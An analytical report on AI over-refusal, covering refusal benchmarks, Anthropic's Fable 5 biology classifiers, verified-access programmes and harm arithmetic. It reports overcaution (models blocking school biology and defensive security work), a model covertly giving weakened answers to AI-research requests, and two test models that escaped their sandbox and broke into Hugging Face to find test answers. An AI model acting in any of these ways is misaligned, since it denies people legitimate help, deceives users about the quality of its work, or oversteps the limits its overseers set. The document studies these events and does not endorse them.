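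The health benchmark has the same weakness. One of its "harmless" prompts asks how to reinterpret the colours in a skin image to support an "illusory melanocytic story". This sounds like a request to invent evidence about a mole, and the 15 models that refused it may well have been right. Grok-4 later sorted the hard prompts by intent, and Zhang and colleagues report results for those it classed as "malicious".

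### Partial answers and rewording

Refusal rates also depend on how researchers treat partial answers. Röttger and colleagues read Llama 2's answers to XSTest's harmless questions and judged that 60% were full or partial refusals. The figure was 48% when measured by a search for refusal phrases and 36% when GPT-4 classified the same answers. Phrase searches miss some refusals and wrongly count other answers as refusals. One search counted GPT-4's reply about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with condolences.

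Researchers also disagree about whether a partial answer is a success. Kim and Kim count a partly refusing or overly cautious answer to a harmless question as a failure, while Zhang and colleagues count a partial answer as useful. In the health results, a phrase search classified two thirds of GPT-5's responses to the hard prompts as refusals, yet Grok-4 rated a high share of GPT-5's answers useful. The search probably counted some useful partial answers as refusals, which may explain the discrepancy. Developers who train models to give partial answers could therefore see little change in measured refusal rates.

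Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI judges to compare full refusals with harmful answers. The judges agreed almost perfectly on how often each model refused harmless prompts, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation was only 0.36 for how often models gave harmful answers. They differed most over answers that combined some help with a warning, so harmful answers are harder to measure than refusals of harmless prompts.

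Röttger and colleagues found that a minimal edit to a question, or to the model's general instructions, could turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse, though they did not count how often this happened. Cui and colleagues found that adding an instruction to be helpful and safe raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 points on harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. A test of a model without added instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how a product that adds its own will behave.

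The measured refusal rate also depends on the test. Airavata refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but under 2% of XSTest's, so a developer who used only XSTest would have seen almost no sign of this problem.

### How the weights change the ranking

A developer who must choose between two models may want one number for each. A simple version combines $h$, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully, with $r$, the share of harmless prompts that it refuses:

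$$\text{score} = 1 - \big(w\,h + (1-w)\,r\big)$$

The weight $w$ sets how much harmful answers matter compared with false refusals. In the audit's OR-Bench results, Llama-3-8B had $h = 0.30\%$ and $r = 11.12\%$, while Mistral-7B had $h = 13.79\%$ and $r = 0.04\%$.

| Weight on harmful answers | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.3% | 93.1% | Llama-3-8B |
| 25% | 91.6% | 96.5% | Mistral-7B |

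The models tie at a weight of about 45%. They are the same in both rows, so their ranking depends on how bad the evaluator considers each kind of error, and a bank and a poison-control centre could reasonably disagree about that.

If a developer reported only the percentage of all prompts a model handled correctly, the number of harmful and harmless prompts in the benchmark would determine how much each kind counted, even if nobody chose that weighting. OR-Bench's 600 harmful prompts make up 0.7% of its total, so a model that answered everything, including every harmful request, would score about 99.3%. On XSTest, where 44% of the questions are harmful, the same model would score 56%.

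*Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, a 2026 commentary, recommends reporting the rates of harmful answers and false refusals separately, along with how severe the failures were. An average can hide a few catastrophic answers among thousands of correct ones. The commentary also suggests a hard limit on severely harmful answers and a separate tolerance for false refusals. Setting these limits also involves value judgements, but readers can see and dispute them.

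### What happens after a refusal

These benchmarks record only the reply to a single message. In real use, a person who is refused might reword the question and get an answer within seconds, try another chatbot, search the web or give up. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people refused health information may turn to less reliable sources. This displacement is plausible, but their benchmark cannot detect it because it involved no users.

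A false refusal rate also counts every refusal equally, however much harm it does. Röttger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that exaggerated caution limits a model's helpfulness but "does not obviously cause harm itself". That is fair for the version of Llama 2 that would not help someone beat their partner at checkers. It is less convincing when a model refuses to answer OR-Bench's question about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries, which a worried parent might ask, or to help a security team understand an attack in progress.

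The refusal rates also don't show how many people are affected. Cui and colleagues had to construct their prompts because randomly chosen ordinary prompts produced very few refusals. A model that refuses half the prompts in a hard test set might refuse one real user in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Researchers would need a representative sample of real conversations to find out. They would often also have to ask people what they did after a refusal, because those people may have tried another company's chatbot next.

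## Biology and security safeguards that turned away legitimate users

Two events in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how refusals affect people with work to finish, which test prompts can't show. In June, Anthropic released a model that, by design, refused almost every question about biology. In July, the AI company Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to investigate a break-in, but the models' safeguards blocked the evidence.

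### What Fable 5 would not answer

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as its most capable generally available model. It set the safety classifiers that checked each request to flag most requests about biology and chemistry and many about cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice about the switch. Programmers who had built Fable 5 into their own software got only a refusal, unless they had set up such a fallback themselves.

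*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
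| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about a giraffe population in which environmental change favours the tallest. Another asked how long the body takes to restore phosphocreatine, a fuel for muscles, after intense exercise. The tester concluded that the classifier reacted more strongly to school biology than to virology. With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain that difference, but it could not explain the high blocking rates in both subjects.

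The news report *It blocked us at 'hello'* describes a complaint about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!". In the same report, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz says Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. This may explain some odd cases, although the user who typed "hello!" said Claude had not read any files.

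The blocking became a running joke. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes an observer joking that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

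Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could be true even if they blocked almost all biology work. If 4% of sessions concern biology and the classifiers stop them all, the overall rate is 4%, and people who use the model for anything else notice nothing.

The loss also depended on how people used the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports tests by the evaluation company Vals AI on graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions in its place, but 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure, so Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions. Students asking such questions in Anthropic's app lost little because it had this fallback, but people using software without one got no answer to those questions.

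### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced groups and because its models had become better at practical science. For example, the new model could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill could help researchers develop gene therapies, which use such shells to deliver treatments, but it could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

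Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a more worrying result. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. They used Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. If the model can make up for missing expertise in defence, it might do the same for an attacker. The trial can't settle this, because it had only six teams and no group working without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the world-leading experts needed to create new biological weapons, but that it could probably speed up expert teams trying to do so. It said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

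A single request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Some users also hide their purpose. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic found researchers disguising their work to avoid triggering its safeguards, and that one scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify a virus.

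Anthropic argued that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. A better biology classifier arrived about eight weeks after the launch, so the estimate seems realistic.

The broad block left biologists little worse off than a delay would have. Most could still use Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best generally available model until the day of the launch. A launch under the older, narrower block would have served them better, but it would also have given more help to anyone trying to make a weapon. Choosing between the two blocks requires an estimate of how much more help, and how likely somebody was to use it. Anthropic described the remaining risk from new weapons only in words, as "low, but higher than for any previous model", so outsiders can't check whether the broad block's benefits outweighed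 what biologists lost.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be cautious. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news article, reports that the US government imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, at least partly because of a report that users could get around the safeguards. Fable 5 did not return to general use until 1 July. A reported false negative had helped take the company's best model off the market, while false positives had led to jokes and bug reports. Hospital safety leaders who keep useless drug alerts face a similar imbalance between the consequences of missed dangers and false alarms.

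### What changed in August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Before retraining it, staff consulted experts and rewrote the rules it learns from to describe harmless uses in more detail. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now reach Fable 5.

Of every 100 biology requests that the first classifier blocked, the new one would block about 15. If the new classifier correctly allows the other 85, at least 85% of the original blocks were false positives. Some of the remaining 15 probably are too, because Anthropic keeps a "safety margin", deliberately blocking some requests that are very likely harmless.

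But the announcement does not show that the new classifier is right to let these requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how many harmful requests either version misses. Removing the classifier would have reduced fallbacks by 100%, so a fall of 85% doesn't show whether the new version is more accurate or just more lenient. For Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic published both error rates, including the 17% of dangerous actions that got through. It may have a good reason to withhold the biology figure, which could help attackers decide whether to keep trying, but without it readers can't check the company's claim.

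Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. The August announcement applied it to all biology-related fallbacks, while a later one, *Made with Fable 5.1*, applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Researchers could have seen much less improvement than the first description suggests, because their requests are rarely elementary.

Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design to another model, now the newer Opus 5. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development, and Fable 5.1 has the same restriction. Scientists can apply for fewer restrictions through a verification programme, which now covers Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. According to Anthropic's help page, the company also charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model replies.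 The charge is meant to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but a vaccine researcher whose request is blocked may also have to pay it.

### Limits that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on building the most advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed this restriction in its 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman reports that objections began within hours, including from AI safety experts who usually sided with the company. The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice.

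*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower and so produce very few false positives. This is a real advantage, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

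A hidden safeguard leaves the few people it wrongly affects worse off than a refusal would. They get a worse result that looks normal, so they have no reason to try another tool. Everyone else who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether the model made a mistake or the safeguard made the answer worse.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into its systems, then stole credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events. Staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened.

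Hugging Face staff first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The analysis involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The replacement also protected privacy better than the tool that had refused, because the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

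*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, who said the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" and that US models should not have limits on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". Unlike Sacks, Delangue was at the company during the incident, but he also runs a business built around open models.

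The intruders were two OpenAI models. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a report on the incident, explains in an article for the security training organisation SANS that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities and had made them less likely to refuse requests. They escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The attacking models had weakened safeguards, while the defenders faced the full ones. Ordinary criminals wouldn't have had access to those OpenAI models, but they could have downloaded GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did.

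The damage the refusals did is hard to estimate. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, writes that the change of model delayed the response, but Hugging Face does not say by how much. Hugging Face also had the hardware and expertise to switch quickly, which a smaller company might lack.

Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, so outsiders can't tell whether their developers meant to block such work. For Fable 5, at least, such a block would probably have been a mistake, because Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware among the benign cybersecurity uses that its classifiers are not intended to block.

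### Refusals in a student defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern of refusals in 2,390 requests to AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all released in 2024. They refused 12.2% of the requests overall, from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude.

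The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a security-sensitive word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests. The refusal rate also varied by task.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses in advance) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

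The last row seems to conflict with what happened at Hugging Face, but it may only reflect how the researchers sorted the requests. They put each one in the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last on the list. A request to search a log for signs of malware would therefore have counted as malware analysis.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students stated their authority, for example by saying that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers make them too. A model that sees only the text can't check whether the claim is true.

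The refusal rate reached 50% for requests that contained both a claim of authority and a sensitive word, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

The researchers also had a model rewrite requests to remove the claims of authority, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This drop may not show that the claims caused refusals. The paper describes rewriting the refused requests, and if the researchers reran only those, the rate could not have risen. Some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt even with the same wording, because a model's answers vary. A fair test would also have rerun the refused requests unchanged.

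A bigger problem is how the study counted refusals. A program searched each reply for certain phrases, including "potentially dangerous" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of malware might contain either. In a check of 200 replies, the program counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits but consider the patterns sound. I am less sure about the ratio of 2.72, because useful answers about exploits probably contain more of these phrases than useful answers about firewalls.

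The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because tests with questions about killing a Python process show the same mistake of treating wording as intent.

A student whose request is refused can reword it, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent defending a network may be unable to do so and could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

### Do refusals drive people to open-weight models?

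Hugging Face is a clear case of displacement, and biologists have described another. Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, asked several models about saponin, a soap-like substance that breaks open human cells in patient samples so that laboratories can find the DNA of microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, an expert in the subject, scored the best two open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. The comparison covers one question with one judge, as Constantinides and Quick acknowledge, but it shows that a refused researcher can sometimes get an equally good answer from another model within minutes.

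Security researchers report similar problems. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told Begeek that inconsistent refusals are pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM.

People also switch models for other reasons. In Constantinides and Quick's comparison, one of the two best answers cost $0.05, while Opus 5's cost $2.15. A laboratory with thousands of questions might change models for the price alone. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdFense, prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities because a hosted service might leak them. He finds the verification programmes patronising too, but he would still worry about leaks if hosted models refused nothing. Companies can also customise an open-weight model in ways that a hosted one doesn't allow.

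None of these accounts gives the number of people who moved, and no published survey or usage data seems to separate those who left because of refusals from those who left for price, privacy or customisation. Bianco advises security teams to record how often models refuse their requests, which would help, but a refusal rate doesn't show what people did next.

The August change to Fable 5 could help test whether refusals drove users to open-weight models. It sharply reduced blocks on everyday biology but left most research blocked. If refusals did drive users away, the use of open-weight models for everyday biology questions should have fallen afterwards relative to their use for research. A price difference would have affected both uses. Services that offer many companies' models might have the data to check.

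Blocked users probably switch to other models most often where the block provides the least protection. If an open-weight model can answer a question just as well, a refusal delays a biologist or an attacker by only a few minutes. Bianco says that state-sponsored hackers moved to models on their own machines after providers banned them. If no open-weight model can match the blocked one, the refusal keeps something from an attacker, but it also leaves the biologist without an equally good alternative.

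Anthropic applies similar reasoning to software vulnerabilities. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but considers it beneficial for the model to find and fix the rest. By that reasoning, developers need to review their blocks whenever open-weight models improve, because a block that once kept a rare ability from attackers may now only hinder legitimate users.

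## Alternatives to refusal: partial answers and verified access

When a developer can't tell whether a question is dangerous, the model can give a partial answer, or the developer can find out who is asking. OpenAI has trained its models to give partial answers since it released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes that check users' identities and loosen safeguards for those who pass.

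### Rewarding safe and helpful answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two prompts that ask for the same technical figures for igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. Its response depended on the intent suggested by the wording, which anyone can change.

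Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on further prompts while two other models score each answer from 0 to 1. One score, $s$, measures how well the answer complies with OpenAI's safety policy. The other, $h$, measures how much it helps. Training makes answers with a high reward more likely, where the reward is

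$$r = h \times s$$

These invented scores show how the formula treats four answers to the same question:

| Answer | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A seriously unsafe answer scores zero, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low. But the third row scores higher than the second, so the formula can favour a minor violation that makes an answer more helpful.

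An answer can earn a high helpfulness score $h$ either by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives, so a model could earn high rewards while leaving many users' tasks undone.

### How safe completion compares with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. They tested the models on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts about sensitive topics. An AI grader judged whether each answer was safe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

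| Type of prompt | Safety, matched versions | Helpfulness, matched versions | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | similar | small gain | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | small gain | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | similar | gain of more than 1 point | 10 percentage points higher |

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where it matters least, and only slightly on prompts the grader labelled harmless or dual-use. A bare refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point by adding advice without doing any of the task. Some legitimate users may still have benefited, because the grader tended to label doubtful prompts malicious.

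The evidence on severity is stronger. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the matched comparison on these prompts, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point and left safety unchanged.

One exception was malicious prompts about illicit activity, where the matched version with safe-completion training gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal-trained one. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly mild, which a reward that tolerates minor violations might produce.

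OpenAI was testing its own method with an AI grader that applied OpenAI's safety policy. As a check, the researchers gave 2,000 prompts to human reviewers who did not see the policy or know which model had written each answer. In the matched comparison, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the others. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other more helpful 30% of the time.

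An outside test appears much less favourable. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models on describing pictures of written instructions, some of them harmful. An answer to a harmful picture counted as a safe completion only if it described the picture and warned about its content. The three GPT-5 models met this standard in 7.9% of cases on average, and the full GPT-5 met it in 2.2%.

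But GPT-5 gave a direct answer to 97.2% of the harmful pictures, and describing a picture that says "How to make a bomb?" doesn't tell anyone how to make one. The low score mostly reflects missing warnings. The labels are also odd, since the benchmark's human baseline scores 100% for both safe completion and refusal. GPT-5's results on Health-ORSC-Bench depended on the labelling in a similar way.

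### One question, three responses

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the company's systems respond to a request for a working attack on a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on the server. A security engineer who has just installed the fix might make this request to check that it works.

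1. **Refusal.** A message says that the system has flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk. It suggests rewording the request or applying for verified access. The engineer has nothing to work with.
2. **Full answer.** The model writes the attack, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions. The engineer can run the attack against the repaired server and see whether it fails. A criminal could run it against somebody else's server.
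3. **Safe general answer.** The model declines to write the attack but offers a program that checks which software versions are installed, rules for finding signs of an attack in the logs, and a document explaining the flaw and the repair.

The third response still leaves the engineer without a test of the repair, because a version check can confirm that the new software is installed but not that the attack now fails. The same response is enough for a shop owner who only wants to know whether to update the website. The usefulness of a partial answer therefore depends on whether it leaves out the part the user needs.

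The default version of GPT-5.5 may respond in the first or third way. Safe-completion training gives a model a better alternative to refusing, but users don't benefit from it when a separate classifier blocks the chat.

### Checking who is asking

OpenAI gives the full answer only to users it has vetted. In the cyber defence competition, the models couldn't check the students' claims to be defenders. Verified access addresses this problem by having the provider check such claims outside the chat, before the user sends any requests.

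Vetting also lowers the base rate of malicious requests. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. If 1% of all requests for attack code are malicious, about 29% of the flagged requests are malicious. If vetting reduces the malicious share to one in 10,000, only about one in 250 flagged requests is malicious, so using the same classifier for vetted users would block almost only legitimate requests.

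Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October. Its reason for having them is that its generally available models "have conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, gives the current terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis | Authorised attacks that test defences | The same for critical systems, such as power grids |
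| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals need a paid plan and government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. The two higher levels require background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and warns that its safeguards may sometimes block permitted work.

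OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. At first OpenAI was more open than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's expansion of the programme in April with Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

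The OpenAI programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue accepts individuals aged 18 or over and covers defensive work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing and is for approved organisations. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and use a physical security key to sign in. Vetted users must also turn on the looser safeguards in a setting, and those who overlook it still get the standard refusals.

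Access for biologists is narrower. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government. Members use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research. Only a set of US organisations could use the model at the time, though Anthropic planned to admit more life scientists later. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

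### Who the programmes leave out

Freelance penetration testers, whom clients pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, can't apply to Anthropic as individuals for the access level that covers this work. A small firm can apply, but without a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, which excludes a new firm with only one tester, however skilled. Work for clients also requires a separate approval.

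At OpenAI, individuals face a different limit. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, for which looser safeguards require Red. An independent researcher whose request Astra refuses may therefore have to use an older model, like the biologists whose requests Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8. OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue's looser safeguards to Astra.

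Access also depends on location. Daybreak isn't available in every region, though OpenAI says it may expand. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company considers local law and the risk that somebody will divert the capability or compel a member to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a hospital's security team can't resolve them by proving that it is honest.

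Anthropic replies that it wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can" and is working with the US government to admit more organisations to its highest level, in the US and abroad. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days. Neither company's help pages give the number of applicants or the share rejected, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate users the vetting excludes.

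### When there is no time to apply

Two days is quick for an identity check, but the break-in at Hugging Face unfolded over a weekend. A company that applied for Defense Access after discovering a similar attack could still be waiting for approval when the damage was done.

Approval can be faster. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, though this is a single case from the programme's early months. Approval doesn't always bring immediate access. At many organisations an administrator must then assign access to particular staff, and Mythos becomes available through outside cloud services about five business days after approval.

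Even members can lose access when they need it. If an organisation on Anthropic's API exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. An OpenAI user who has lost every means of signing in must wait 48 hours to recover the account, even with a valid recovery key. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

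Offering strangers break-glass access like that in hospitals would be risky, because an attacker could take the working exploit and leave before the review. An AI company could more safely offer it to members it has already vetted, for example by letting a Defense Access team use Red Team tools for a day. In practice, everyone else would have to apply before an attack, which favours organisations with someone to plan for one.

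### Stolen accounts and stored data

A thief who takes over a vetted account gets looser safeguards than a new customer would, and the provider has less reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers. It doesn't say that any belonged to members of the verification programmes, but those accounts would be more valuable to steal. Attackers also try to evade location checks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes covert accounts that used US proxies to avoid identification and get around regional blocks.

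The companies have responded by making accounts harder to steal. OpenAI's physical keys hold a credential that nobody can copy to another device. Anthropic currently makes members of Defense Access replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon expires. From 15 December 2026, it will ban long-lived keys at that level and require phishing-resistant sign-in.

None of this stops a vetted employee who decides to misuse the access. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data, which it monitors for such misuse. A security team's data may include a client's passwords or details of an unrepaired flaw. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations whose agreements barred the company from retaining their data. Anthropic has since relaxed this rule for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable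 or Mythos models.

Anthropic's longer-term solution is to keep the data on cloud storage that the customer controls, while Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse. By default, the customer's staff would carry out any human review. This protects the customer's secrets from Anthropic, but if the misuse comes from inside the customer's organisation, the reviewer could be a colleague of the person responsible, or even that person.

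## How to count lost usefulness as a safety cost

A provider can loosen a block for people it has vetted, but the block still applies to everyone else, and someone has to decide how strict it should be. That means comparing the harm the block prevents with the harm it causes. The arithmetic is easy, but some of the numbers are very hard to find.

### Three kinds of loss

Suppose a chatbot's filter blocks questions about how people break into email accounts and turns away three harmless users. A student writing an essay finds the answer in a library book the next day. A retired teacher doesn't learn how to lock out an intruder who has just broken into their account, and loses the account. An office worker searches the web instead to find out whether a password has leaked, and types it into a fake checking site that steals it.

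The student was inconvenienced, the teacher was harmed by not getting needed help, and the office worker was harmed by using a substitute that was less safe than the chatbot. Only the two harms are safety costs. A company should still weigh the student's lost day when it designs the filter, but if evaluators added such inconveniences to the safety total, enough trivial annoyances could outweigh a serious injury.

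Inconvenience can still reduce safety later, as when staff at the fictional company stopped using encrypted memory sticks to make time for password changes. In such cases, an evaluator should count the incidents that follow but not the annoyance itself.

### Harm prevented and harm added

A block prevents harm only if it stops somebody who then can't get the same help elsewhere. Let $M$ be the number of malicious requests, $s$ the share that the filter blocks, $f$ the share of blocked attackers who fail to succeed by other means, and $H$ the harm that each success would do:

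$$\text{harm prevented} = M \times s \times f \times H$$

On the other side, let $N$ be the number of harmless requests, $q$ the share that the filter blocks, $d$ the share of those blocked users who move to a less safe substitute, $h$ the added harm to each of them, and $D$ the total harm from help denied:

$$\text{harm added} = N \times q \times d \times h + D$$

The added harm $h$ is the harm from the substitute minus the harm from the original tool. It can be negative, because some substitutes are safer. For example, when Hugging Face used a replacement model, the company's credentials stayed on its own machines.

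For the email filter, let one unit of harm be one stolen account, and leave out $D$ for now.

1. The chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious. The filter blocks 90 of the 100.
2. Half of the blocked attackers succeed elsewhere, so the filter stops 45 attacks.
3. The filter also blocks 5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 49,995.
4. A fifth of those users, about 10,000, turn to something less safe.
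5. Each of them has a one-in-100 chance of losing an account as a result, which is 0.01 units of harm each and about 100 units in total.

The filter prevents more harm than it adds if $45H$ is greater than 100, so the break-even point is about 2.2 stolen accounts per successful attacker. Someone who learns to break into email accounts will probably steal more than two, so this filter looks worthwhile. But changing a single assumption could easily reverse that conclusion.

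| Assumption | Break-even harm per malicious success |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.2 |
| One in 1,000 of the other blocked users loses an account for lack of help | 3.1 |
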